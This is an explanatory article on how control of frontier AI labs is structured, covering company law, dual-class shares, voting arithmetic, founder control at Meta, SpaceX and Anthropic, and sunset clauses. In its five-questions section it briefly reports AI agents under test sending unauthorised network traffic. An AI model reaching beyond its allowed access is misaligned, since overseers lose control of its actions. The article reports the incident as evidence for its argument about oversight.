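# Governance designs that prevent any single person from controlling a frontier AI lab

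## What it takes to control an AI company

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, the handful of such companies includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX (which acquired Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026) and DeepSeek in China. At some of these companies one founder has enough votes to overrule everybody else, while at others the founders share that power or have handed part of it to a trust or a foundation. Lawyers, investors and AI researchers have tried or proposed many ways to prevent one person from controlling such a company, including limits on special shares, government vetoes and internal rules on who may instruct the models.

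Most of these devices alter the ordinary rules of company law, so they are hard to understand without knowing those rules. The law described below is mainly Delaware's, because Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated there. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which has a different statute with the same basic structure.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

Each share in a company normally carries a vote and economic rights, meaning a claim on dividends and on the proceeds of a sale. Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors, usually once a year, and the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes the board responsible for running the business. The board usually appoints and removes the officers, most importantly the chief executive, though the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) can prescribe another method. The chief executive hires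 everyone else, directly or through managers.

The charter, or certificate of incorporation, takes precedence over the bylaws. It sets out share classes and voting rights, binds the company, and can override many of the defaults in the Delaware Code. Under the Code, each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and a company may issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting rights. A charter can also reserve certain board seats for one class of shares to fill, give some directors more votes than others, or transfer a power from the board to someone else. Changing the charter usually takes a board resolution and then a shareholder vote, so whoever controls both can rewrite the rules, unless the charter sets stricter requirements for amendments.

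Elections reward a majority out of all proportion. By default the candidates with the most votes win, and shareholders can cast their full vote for every open seat. A holder with 50.1% of the votes therefore fills all the seats, and the holders of the other 49.9% fill none. (A charter can soften this with cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder pile all their votes on one candidate.)

Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director without giving a reason, except that on a board with staggered terms they normally need cause. Where one class of shares elects certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Directors cannot remove a fellow director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* recounts that the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, repeated this rule in 2010 in *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, when it struck down a bylaw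 that would have shrunk the board. A board can therefore dismiss a founder as chief executive but cannot remove the founder as a director. If the founder also has most of the votes, the founder may then be able to remove the directors who voted for the dismissal.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them not to put their own interests first. The Delaware Code protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This is sensible, since no outside director can inspect everything, but at an AI company it also means that much of what the board knows about the models may come from the people it supervises.

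OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, states the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

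Public benefit corporation status binds directors less than its name suggests. Under the Delaware Code, directors meet their duty to balance shareholder and public interests with any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. The public purpose creates no duty to the people who stand to benefit from it. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balance or, if the company is listed on an exchange, those who own the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. A pension fund could easily hold that much, but someone harmed by a model who owns no shares could not sue on this basis. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that public benefit status lets directors weigh public interests without making them directly accountable to anyone but shareholders, and gives this as a reason for creating a trust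 with power over the company's board.

Under stock exchange rules, a controlled company is one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than half of the votes for directors, according to Morrison Foerster's *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018). Such a company can skip some of the exchange's rules on independence. According to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or the usual compensation committee. Anthropic and SpaceX are both controlled companies, but the majority holder is one man at SpaceX and a company with seven members at Anthropic, so the label doesn't show whether a single person is in charge.

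A *controller* here means a person or group that can, acting alone, decide shareholder votes or choose most directors. Anthropic has two, because its founders' company decides general shareholder votes and its trust chooses most of the board. Delaware's test for a "controlling stockholder" is wider. It covers anyone with a majority of the votes or the right to pick most directors, and also anyone with at least a third of the votes and managerial authority, if the two together amount to the power of a majority holder.

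### Four layers of control

Everyday talk about who "controls" a company runs together four powers that different people can hold.

Shareholder votes decide board elections, mergers and charter changes. Musk held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX before it sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

A company's charter can separate the power to choose directors from the general shareholder vote. Technology journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but appoints and removes all of its directors. SpaceX instead uses this separation to entrench its founder, Elon Musk. In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that holders of its ten-vote Class B shares would elect 51% of the directors for as long as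 one such share existed. Musk's majority of Class B shares would therefore let him elect most of the board even if his share of the overall vote fell below half.

A company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive, but at SpaceX only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Musk controls those shares, so he can be removed only if he votes against himself, as fund managers complained in a letter covered by Fortune (2026).

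The last layer is day-to-day command, which includes the power to direct engineers, assign the machines that train and run the models, and log in to the models themselves. Company law adds little here beyond the general rule that the board oversees the business. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI does have a written rule for release decisions. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release, but a committee of the foundation can halt the release.

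A chief executive can control an AI company's models without controlling its board. In an invented example, Mara Lind is chief executive of Halden AI and owns 3% of its shares. Two investment funds own most of the rest and elected all five directors, any three of whom can dismiss her. But Lind is one of two people whose credentials can start a large job on the company's machines. She tells a small team to set several thousand copies of the newest model to work on a project of her own and to leave it out of the monthly report. The directors next meet in five weeks, so the project runs for that long before they find out. Even after they vote to dismiss her, the head of security, whom Lind hired, still has to cancel her credentials.

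Holding votes gives a person power more slowly than running the company does. A founder who has 60% of the votes but no job at the company can regain command only in stages, by removing the directors, seating new ones and having them appoint a new chief executive. Each stage takes time, leaves a record and gives other people a chance to object. A design that deals only with shares therefore protects against less than it appears to. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that organisations mostly give control away, one delegation at a time, until nobody in them can refuse. They also distinguish technical control, whether anyone can actually stop a system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it, and Halden's directors had the authority but lacked the information.

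### The deciding group

The deciding group is the smallest number of people whose agreement is enough for a decision to go through. Finding it requires identifying the individuals who vote inside each institution, and the number varies by decision.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a single special share at Anthropic carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many ordinary shares exist. The seven co-founders own the company that holds this share. While all seven remain, any four who agree can carry a general shareholder vote. If no majority of them agrees, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares, so the Class A shareholders decide the outcome. The founders have no vote on the board seats that the trust fills. Three trustees can decide who fills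 those seats, assuming that the trustees act by simple majority.

A minority of directors can make a board's decisions. Under Delaware's default rules, a board can meet if a majority of its directors attend, and a majority of those present can decide. Three directors on a board of seven can therefore make a decision if only four attend.

A decision to act can also require more people than a decision to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of rocket launches, where every station answers in turn and all must agree to launch, so a single "no-go" halts it. A lab could use the same rule for releasing a model, but this would give each person in the chain a veto that they might use badly.

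Counting the people who share control can overstate how widely it is shared, and no charter can fully fix this. If three of four founders owe their fortunes to the fourth and have never voted against that person, the number of independent decision-makers is closer to one.

### Five questions to ask of any device

A device can look sound on one layer and fail on another. These questions help to find the place.

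1. Who can remove the chief executive? The legal answer may be a board, but if the chief executive can replace that board, it is the chief executive. At SpaceX there is no need to go that far, since Musk's own shares decide the matter directly.

2. Who chooses the people doing the checking? Anthropic's founders had a part in selecting the first trustees of its trust. Frazier thought this might help to preserve the company's mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. At OpenAI many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that they oversee.

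3. Who can change the rule? A safeguard is only as strong as the procedure for repealing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as allowing the founders, together with the employees, to overrule the trust. If so, the trustees choose most of the directors on terms that other people can revise.

4. What can the checkers see? In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. If staff with direct access took two months, a part-time director who reads summaries would probably do worse.

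5. Can the checkers act before staff, investors or partners force a reversal? OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out.

The last question is the hardest to answer in advance, because an unused power leaves no evidence of whether it works. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each lab publish whether anyone has ever used or tested its power to stop a system, and they would accept an admission that nobody has. The same standard seems fair for boards and trusts.

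### Who elects the board

The table gives the position at six companies in December 2026. The last column is the deciding group for choosing most of the directors.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Deciding group for a board majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its trust elects four of seven; the co-founders' company decides the vote on the other three | Three trustees, if they act by majority |
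| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all of them | A majority of the foundation's board |
| Google (through its parent, Alphabet) | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes | Two |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of the votes | One |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Class B shareholders elect 51%, all shareholders the rest; Musk controls both votes | One |
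| DeepSeek | Its owners; the founder, Liang Wenfeng, has the controlling stake | One |

The entries for Alphabet and DeepSeek are less certain than the others because they are based on ownership in 2025. Page and Brin have a majority only when they vote together. DeepSeek is private and publishes no prospectus, and outsiders know little about its internal rules. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk elects most of the board as long as he holds a majority of the Class B votes, and the rest as long as he holds a majority of all votes combined.

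Until now, a person in control of a company has needed many engineers, managers and officials to carry out an extreme plan, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell someone. If AI systems can do that work, far fewer people will be in a position to refuse, and the rules that determine who controls the company will matter much more.

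## Shares that carry extra votes

In a dual-class company, some shares carry more votes than others but have the same economic rights. A founder who keeps the shares with extra votes can sell most of the company and still decide every shareholder vote. This is how Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

According to Adams and Ferreira's *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026), an American company first authorised common stock without votes in 1898. By 1926, after loud criticism from academics, the New York Stock Exchange refused to list such shares, but unequal votes came back during the takeover wave of the 1980s. Since 1994, the American exchanges have all let companies list with several classes of stock but barred them from reducing existing shareholders' votes once listed. Founders who want extra votes therefore have good reason to secure them before the initial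 public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public.

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 37 dual-class companies among the 90 that went public in the United States in 2025. That is 41%, compared with an average of about 10% since 1980. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 were dual-class.

### The arithmetic of control

Insiders usually hold a special class of shares, often called Class B, and the public buys Class A shares with one vote each. A special share carries ten votes at most dual-class companies and 20 in more extreme cases, according to Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows new listings. The ticket seller StubHub gave its special shares 100 votes each.

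Let *s* be the fraction of the company's stock that the founder owns, and *k* the number of votes on each special share. Assume that all of the founder's shares are special and that nobody else has any. For every 100 shares in the company, the founder casts 100*ks* votes and everyone else together casts 100(1 − *s*). The founder's fraction of the votes, *v*, is then

*v* = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

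The founder has a majority when *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means when *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1).

| Votes per special share (*k*) | Share of the stock needed for half of the votes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (no extra votes) | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

A founder who owns 20% of the stock, with ten votes a share when everyone else gets one, has 200 votes for every 80 the other shareholders have, or about 71% of the total.

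Growing companies issue new shares to raise money and pay staff, and this dilutes the founder. If the company issues new ordinary shares equal to a fraction *n* of its existing stock, the founder's votes stay the same while everyone else's increase:

*v* = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s* + *n*)

The founder with 20% keeps a majority until *n* reaches 1.2, by which point the company has more than doubled its stock. In a company with one vote per share, a founder who starts with 60% is down to half once *n* reaches 0.2. If the new shares carry no votes at all, *v* doesn't move, however many the company issues. (Anthropic's Class F share is immune to dilution for a different reason, since its charter fixes that share's portion of the vote.)

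Founders also lose votes by selling. Special shares normally turn into ordinary ones when they pass to an outsider, so the buyer gets one vote where the seller had ten. A founder who sells half of a 20% stake drops from 71% of the votes to 53%, the same fall as if the company had doubled its number of shares. A founder who wants cash without losing control therefore has a strong reason to ask for nonvoting shares.

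### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The holdings in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before its annual meeting, fit the formula closely. In April 2026 Zuckerberg controlled 341.8 million of the 342.4 million Class B shares, which have ten votes each, and a small number of Class A shares. Together these made up 13.5% of Meta's stock. For a 13.5% stake, the formula gives 60.9% of the votes, and Meta reports 60.8%. The figures differ slightly because other people own a few Class B shares and a few of Zuckerberg's shares are Class A.

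Dilution does not threaten his control in the near term. On those figures, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, increasing its total shares by 48%, before his share of the votes fell to half. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, those new shares would be worth more than $700 billion.

No single person controls Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its *2026 Proxy Statement* reports that founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, or 52.7% together. In *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, published by PRI (a network of institutional investors), the investors proposing equal voting say the pair own less than 11% of the stock. If the two voted against each other, the other shareholders would decide the outcome.

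Page and Brin's joint majority is also thinner than Zuckerberg's. They would lose it if they sold about 71 million Class B shares between them, less than a tenth of what they hold. Alphabet pays its executives and outside directors in units of a third class of stock, Class C, which carries no votes. Those awards don't dilute the founders' votes, whereas awards of Class A shares would. Page and Brin sit on the board, but Sundar Pichai runs the company day to day, while at Meta and SpaceX the person who controls the vote also runs the company.

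Musk's position at SpaceX is the strongest of the three. According to the cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he would hold 82.4% of the votes after the IPO, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares fully used their option to buy more, which they did. Adams and Ferreira estimate his economic stake at about 42%. The formula would give him 88% of the votes if that stake were all in ten-vote Class B shares, but his actual share is lower because he holds some Class A shares and a few other people own Class B. Before the listing, he held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, according to investingLive (2026).

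Only SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Musk from his posts, and he has most of their votes. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who studies corporate control, told Reuters that the provision is "not common". Class B shareholders alone also choose most of the directors, so the formula matters less at SpaceX than at Meta.

Musk's control may also outlast him. According to *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), an unsigned analysis that quotes the filing, Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to his relatives or to trusts that he or they control, but lose the extra votes when they go to anyone else. The same analysis notes that SpaceX has authorised ten billion nonvoting Class C shares, mainly for paying staff and buying other companies. SpaceX could issue these shares without reducing his voting power.

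xAI, which develops the Grok models, was already part of SpaceX when this charter took effect on completion of the IPO in June 2026. SpaceX's accounts treat its acquisition of xAI as a deal between entities under common control. The merger gave xAI many new part-owners, but the same man was still in charge.

### Founders of private labs

A founder who takes no outside money can keep control without special shares. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek with funds from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he co-founded, and still held the controlling stake in 2025. DeepSeek has no public shareholders to file proposals, so outsiders would have little chance of learning about an internal disagreement, let alone influencing it.

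In spring 2025, Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, was raising $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, the seven-month-old company she had founded. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that the terms gave her control of the board through a vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board with *m* other directors, she would cast *m* + 1 of the 2*m* + 1 votes. Adding independent directors would make the board look more balanced, but she would keep her majority because her vote would grow with each new seat.

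Palazzolo reports in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that the arrangement covers decisions such as accepting an offer for the company, firing executives and approving their pay. Lawyers told her it was unprecedented. Both reports describe terms from the fundraising, and the final charter may differ. If the reports are accurate, the board lacked the usual power to dismiss its chief executive from the start, because Murati could outvote the other directors.

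Mira Murati's extra votes could not stop employees from leaving Thinking Machines. In January 2026 several key employees left within a week and returned to OpenAI, as Kahn and Goldman reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. Because skilled researchers are scarce, their ability to leave may restrain a founder more than any clause in the charter. That restraint will weaken if AI systems take over more of the researchers' work.

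### When shareholders object

Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly asked for equal votes. The resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asks the board to work towards one vote per share and suggests phasing out the extra votes within seven years. In May 2026 it received 1.31 billion votes in favour (26%) and 3.65 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

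Zuckerberg alone had 3.42 billion votes. Meta doesn't publish how he used them, but its board opposed the proposal, and he is very unlikely to have supported it. If he cast all his votes against, about 85% of the other votes were in favour. According to PRI, the proposal's backers calculated a similar figure, 84%, for 2024. Another proposal at the 2026 meeting asked Meta to publish results separately for each class of shares, which would have made these estimates unnecessary. It also failed, although about 65% of the other votes supported it on the same assumption.

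Director elections went the same way. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won his seat with 83% of the votes. But if Zuckerberg voted for him, outside shareholders withheld 55% of their votes. They could not have kept any director off Meta's board, and even if the proposal for equal voting had passed, it would only have been a request to the directors, whom Zuckerberg elects.

A lawsuit did more to check Zuckerberg's control. In April 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then known, proposed giving every shareholder two new nonvoting shares for each share they owned. Zuckerberg had promised to give away most of his fortune, and the nonvoting shares would have let him do so while keeping his votes. His own votes carried the plan at the shareholder meeting. Investors sued in Delaware, arguing that the plan extended his control and gave them nothing in return. The company dropped the plan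 in September 2017, days before a trial at which he was due to testify.

The suit stopped Zuckerberg from entrenching his control further, but he kept all the votes he already had. He said that Facebook's share price had risen so much that he could fund his giving and still keep control for at least 20 years.

In June 2017, Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive after months of scandal over the company's conduct and a demand from five large investors that he go. He held shares with extra votes, but they did not give him control of the company. Benchmark, one of the five investors, put his share of the votes at about 16% in a lawsuit it filed against him that August. His resignation is sometimes cited as proof that investors can remove a founder with special shares, but it does not show that they can remove one who has control. Kalanick also kept his board seat and the right to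 fill two others, which he did that September without consulting the other directors. In October the board agreed to abolish the extra votes as part of a package of changes tied to an investment by SoftBank, the Japanese technology group.

Adam Neumann of WeWork, which rented out office space, had a majority of the votes and lost it within about ten weeks. When the company filed for an IPO in August 2019, his special shares carried 20 votes each. Investors objected to WeWork's losses and to his private dealings with the company. In September WeWork cut the votes per share to ten, then to three when he resigned as chief executive later that month. Under the formula, this raised the stake needed for control from 4.8% to 9.1% and then to 25%. The IPO collapsed, and by October WeWork was within weeks of running out of cash. SoftBank rescued it on condition that Neumann leave the board and give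 up his remaining control, and offered him an exit package reportedly worth up to $1.7 billion.

### Does the need for money weaken a controller?

WeWork may not show that controllers generally give way when they need new money. If they do, AI companies should be easy to discipline, because they spend enormous sums on chips and data centres.

SpaceX is a clear counterexample. In the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), dated June 9, large investors urged the company to give all its shares equal votes, or at least to set a date for the extra votes to end. Six days later, SpaceX closed the largest IPO on record up to that time, having kept its two classes of stock and conceded nothing on equal votes. It sold every share on offer and raised about $85.7 billion, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp.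 Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

A founder's bargaining position seems to depend mostly on how many investors are offering money. WeWork needed money that only SoftBank would provide, while SpaceX had more willing buyers than shares. A study of nearly 6,000 American IPOs from 1994 to 2019 by Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov, which Adams and Ferreira summarise, supports this. Founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of IPOs in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. Founders were more likely to have control, and had more votes relative to their economic stake, when private funds in their industry had more money waiting to invest. Among venture-backed companies, those that had raised more rounds gave their founders less control, as one would expect if investors gain some control each time a company raises money.

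Leading AI labs currently have many willing investors, so those investors have little leverage. Thinking Machines obtained its reported terms before it was a year old. Meta hardly needs outside money, since it earned $83 billion from its operations in 2025. If enthusiasm for AI fell sharply, investors might win concessions from labs that rely on outside funding. But a controller could misuse a powerful model while funding is easy to raise, and investors who rescue a failing lab will care first about getting their money back.

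### The case for founder control

Founders and their boards defend extra votes mainly by arguing that good research takes longer than shareholders will wait. Fortune (2026) reported before the SpaceX listing that companies pitch the structure as a way for founders to pursue a long-term vision, and Meta's board gave the same reason for opposing equal votes. The argument has some force in AI, where a lab may spend billions of dollars on a line of research years before it earns anything. Outsiders also struggle to judge the work, and may push out a founder who is right.

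The argument also applies to safety. A founder whom nobody can outvote could hold back a profitable model because it is dangerous, even if shareholders were furious, while an ordinary chief executive might lose their job for doing so. Musk made a related point in 2025 when he explained why he wanted more votes at Tesla, which has one class of shares. He said he was uncomfortable with "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the advice of firms that recommend how shareholders should vote.

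Adams and Ferreira object that visionaries can be mistaken, and an arrangement that protects them does so even when they are wrong. A founder who can delay a dangerous model can also release it over the objections of every other director. Most people find a robot army more worrying if its commander cannot be removed.

### What researchers have measured

Investors in dual-class companies have done fairly well compared with investors in single-class companies. Ritter followed 9,253 companies that went public between 1980 and 2024 for up to three years each. On average, dual-class shares trailed the market by 6.7 percentage points and single-class shares trailed it by 22 points. Among technology companies, dual-class shares beat the market by 13.8 points, while single-class shares trailed it by 15.4.

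These averages don't show that extra votes help. The founders with the best prospects can demand the most control, so their companies might have prospered under any structure. Also, Ritter measured returns from the close of the first day's trading. If investors dislike the structure, the share price will already be lower by then, and the later returns won't reflect it.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) tried to measure that discount. They studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, where insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights, and compared each company's market value with the value of its assets (a ratio called Tobin's q). Companies were generally worth less when the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake was wider, and worth more when that stake was larger. But companies choose their own share structure, so a third factor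 could explain both the votes and the value. When the researchers tried to correct for this, the effect of votes almost disappeared, while the benefit of a large economic stake mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the correction worked, but they regard the benefit of a large stake as the study's most robust finding. If it is right, a founder like Zuckerberg, with 13.5% of the stock, should worry investors more than one like Musk, with 42%.

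Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied 503 dual-class companies to find out how shareholders lose money. They found that as insiders' votes grew relative to their economic rights, chief executives earned more, investors reacted less favorably to acquisitions, and a dollar of the company's cash was worth less to outside shareholders. They did not separate the effect of insiders' many votes from the effect of their small stake.

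How investors value dual-class companies depends on the company's age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of the IPO year, the average Tobin's q was 3.20 for the dual-class group and 2.81 for the other, a premium of 14%. From the seventh year onwards, the dual-class group's q was about 0.2 lower than the other group's. Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern in 920 companies between 1971 and 2015. When a mature company announced that it would give all its shares equal votes, its stock rose 4.4% more than expected, but the same announcement had no effect on the stock of young companies. Advocates of expiry dates for special votes rely heavily on results like these.

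Studies have found surprisingly little evidence that extra votes keep chief executives in their jobs, except where takeovers are concerned. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) compared each of 79 dual-class companies with two similar single-class companies. The typical chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the IPO at the dual-class companies and 4.4 at the others, but the whole difference came from takeovers, which were twice as common at single-class companies. Excluding takeovers, about 7% of chief executives left each year in both groups, and bad performance led to departures about equally often. Adams and Ferreira, with a much larger sample, also found no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer.

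That should be reassuring about dual-class companies in general, but less so about Meta and SpaceX. In an earlier study of IPOs from 1988 to 2017, Field and Lowry (2022) found that in nearly 60% of dual-class companies the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes. Often a parent company or a family held the special shares instead. A board can dismiss a chief executive with so few votes in the ordinary way. Aran and colleagues did find that departures were unrelated to how many votes the chief executive held, but with only 79 companies they could easily have missed an effect among the few chief executives who held a majority.

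All these studies measure outcomes for shareholders and managers, not public safety. A company's share price reflects harm to other people only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A lab that caused a disaster but didn't have to pay for the damage could still raise the average return in Ritter's table.

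## Sunset clauses: when special voting rights end

A sunset clause is a charter term that ends special voting rights on a set date or when a stated event occurs. Each special share then becomes an ordinary share with one vote, so the founder's voting power falls to match their stake in the company.

How much control a founder would lose under such a clause depends on how much of the company they own. At Meta, it would cut Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 61% to 13.5%. At SpaceX, it would cut Musk's from 82% to about 42%, and he would still win any matter decided by a majority of the votes cast unless more than 72% of the other shares voted against him.

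### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed date is the hardest trigger for a controller to avoid, because it arrives whatever the controller does. The dates vary widely. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) cites figures from the Council of Institutional Investors on 24 companies that listed with such a clause. About 32% chose seven years, 37% ten, 21% longer, and the rest five. Workday, a software company, listed in 2012 with a 20-year clause, which would expire when its two founders were 91 and 66. A controller facing an approaching date can try to amend the charter or can sell the controlling block at a premium while it still carries control.

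A clause can instead take effect when the founder's stake falls below a threshold, and its effect depends on how that stake is measured. At Yelp, the extra votes were to end once the special shares made up less than 10% of all shares. Issuing new shares to staff or investors lowers that percentage even if the founder sells nothing. At Pinterest, holders lose their extra votes after seven years only if they have dropped below half of their holding at the IPO, so a founder who never sells can keep the extra votes indefinitely.

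Thresholds also tend to be too low to remove a controller. A founder with ten-vote shares loses the majority at a stake of 9.1%, even without a sunset clause. A 10% threshold therefore takes effect when the founder has about 53% of the votes and is already close to losing control.

Under a transfer trigger, special shares lose their extra votes when they pass to an outsider. This rule is common, and in *Designing Dual Class Sunsets*, Moore (2019) argues for building sunset clauses around it. A controller can avoid the trigger by selling nothing, or by selling only ordinary or nonvoting shares. Exceptions for relatives and family trusts, like those at SpaceX, let control pass to the next generation.

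The last common trigger is the founder's death, incapacity or departure. Death is easy to verify, but incapacity requires somebody to declare the founder unfit. Departure depends on how the clause defines it, since a founder might resign as chief executive and stay on as chairman. Fisch and Solomon give the example of Sumner Redstone, who at 95 and in declining health still formally controlled the broadcaster CBS through his family's company. In practice, his daughter had taken over that control.

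Most sunset clauses leave the timing to the controller. In *Sticking around Too Long*, Kim and Michaely found that about two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset clause, but most of these clauses depended on share transfers or the size of a stake. According to Adams and Ferreira's summary of the study, only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had moved to equal voting rights by the end of that period.

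A controller may also be able to extend or delete the sunset clause. Either change requires amending the charter, and the special votes normally count in that decision, so a founder with 60% of the votes can win the shareholder vote alone. The clause binds such a founder only if the charter gives ordinary shareholders a separate vote on the change, or if a court requires one.

### The argument for an expiry date

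Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel make the best-known case against permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may begin with an advantage over any replacement, but argue that this advantage tends to fade as the business, its markets and the founder change, while the founder's reasons for keeping control remain.

Suppose equal votes would raise the company's value by *G*, the founder owns a fraction *s* of the stock, and control is worth *B* to the founder personally. The founder gains from giving up control only if *sG* is greater than *B*. If *G* is $20 billion and the founder owns 10%, the founder's share of the gain is $2 billion. A founder who values control at $3 billion will refuse, and the other shareholders will miss out on $18 billion. Selling shares gives the founder even less reason to give up control, because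 it lowers *s* but not *B*. Even a critic of mandatory expiry dates, writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concedes that controllers may hold on too long for this reason.

*B* could be far larger at a frontier AI lab than at a newspaper or a software company. Some founders might value control over very capable models more than any rise in the share price, in which case they would not give it up voluntarily for any realistic *G*.

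Fisch and Solomon accept that founders can outstay their usefulness but doubt that a date chosen at the IPO will catch the right moment. If the founder's strategy is bad, seven years is much too long to wait, and if it is good, the clause may remove the founder's protection halfway through. They found no sign that companies match the length of the clause to the business or to the founder's age. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) points out that Steve Jobs produced the iPhone long after Apple's IPO. (Apple, though, had one vote per share.)

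A known expiry date can also distort decisions as it approaches. John Coffee, a Columbia law professor, calls such a date a "sharp cliff". A founder who will lose control next year has reason to move good opportunities to another company, take excessive risks or arrange a sale that lets them keep a job. At an AI lab, the same pressure could lead a founder to rush the training or release of a powerful model before anyone can object.

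Many advocates of fixed dates would let shareholders vote to extend the special voting rights of a founder who is doing well. Fisch and Solomon object that outside shareholders have a conflict of interest in that vote, because they gain valuable control if they refuse the extension. Fisch and Solomon also see a contradiction in trusting these shareholders to judge a founder's long-term plan, when the usual defence of extra votes is that outsiders judge such plans badly. When a lab's decisions affect people who own no shares, a bias towards ending one-person control seems a smaller problem than it would be if only investors were affected.

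### What the valuation studies show

Jackson (2018), then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), attacked perpetual founder control in a speech, comparing it to royalty. His staff had examined 157 dual-class IPOs from the previous 15 years, 71 with sunset clauses and 86 without. According to IAS Plus' *SEC commissioner calls for curb on dual-class ‘forever’ shares* (2018), companies without a clause traded at a significant discount seven or more years after listing.

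Jackson presented this analysis as preliminary, and it can't show that the clauses caused the difference. Founders willing to accept an end to their control may run better companies. The Council of Institutional Investors also knew of only three fixed-date clauses that had reached their end dates by 2018, so most of the difference must have arisen while founders still had their extra votes or after some other trigger had ended them.

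*The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) offers better evidence on timing. The early premium and later discount it found in 563 matched pairs of companies had different sources. Adams and Ferreira report that only companies managed by a founder younger than 49 had the premium at the IPO, and that it was large, about 0.7 in Tobin's *q*. Over the next eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34%, and the gap between their votes and their stake grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The discount in the seventh and eighth years was concentrated in companies where that gap had widened.

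Cremers and colleagues argue that their results support fixed dates no earlier than seven years after listing. But their last finding supports a stake threshold at least as well. If companies lose value because founders sell down while keeping their votes, a clause could target the selling directly.

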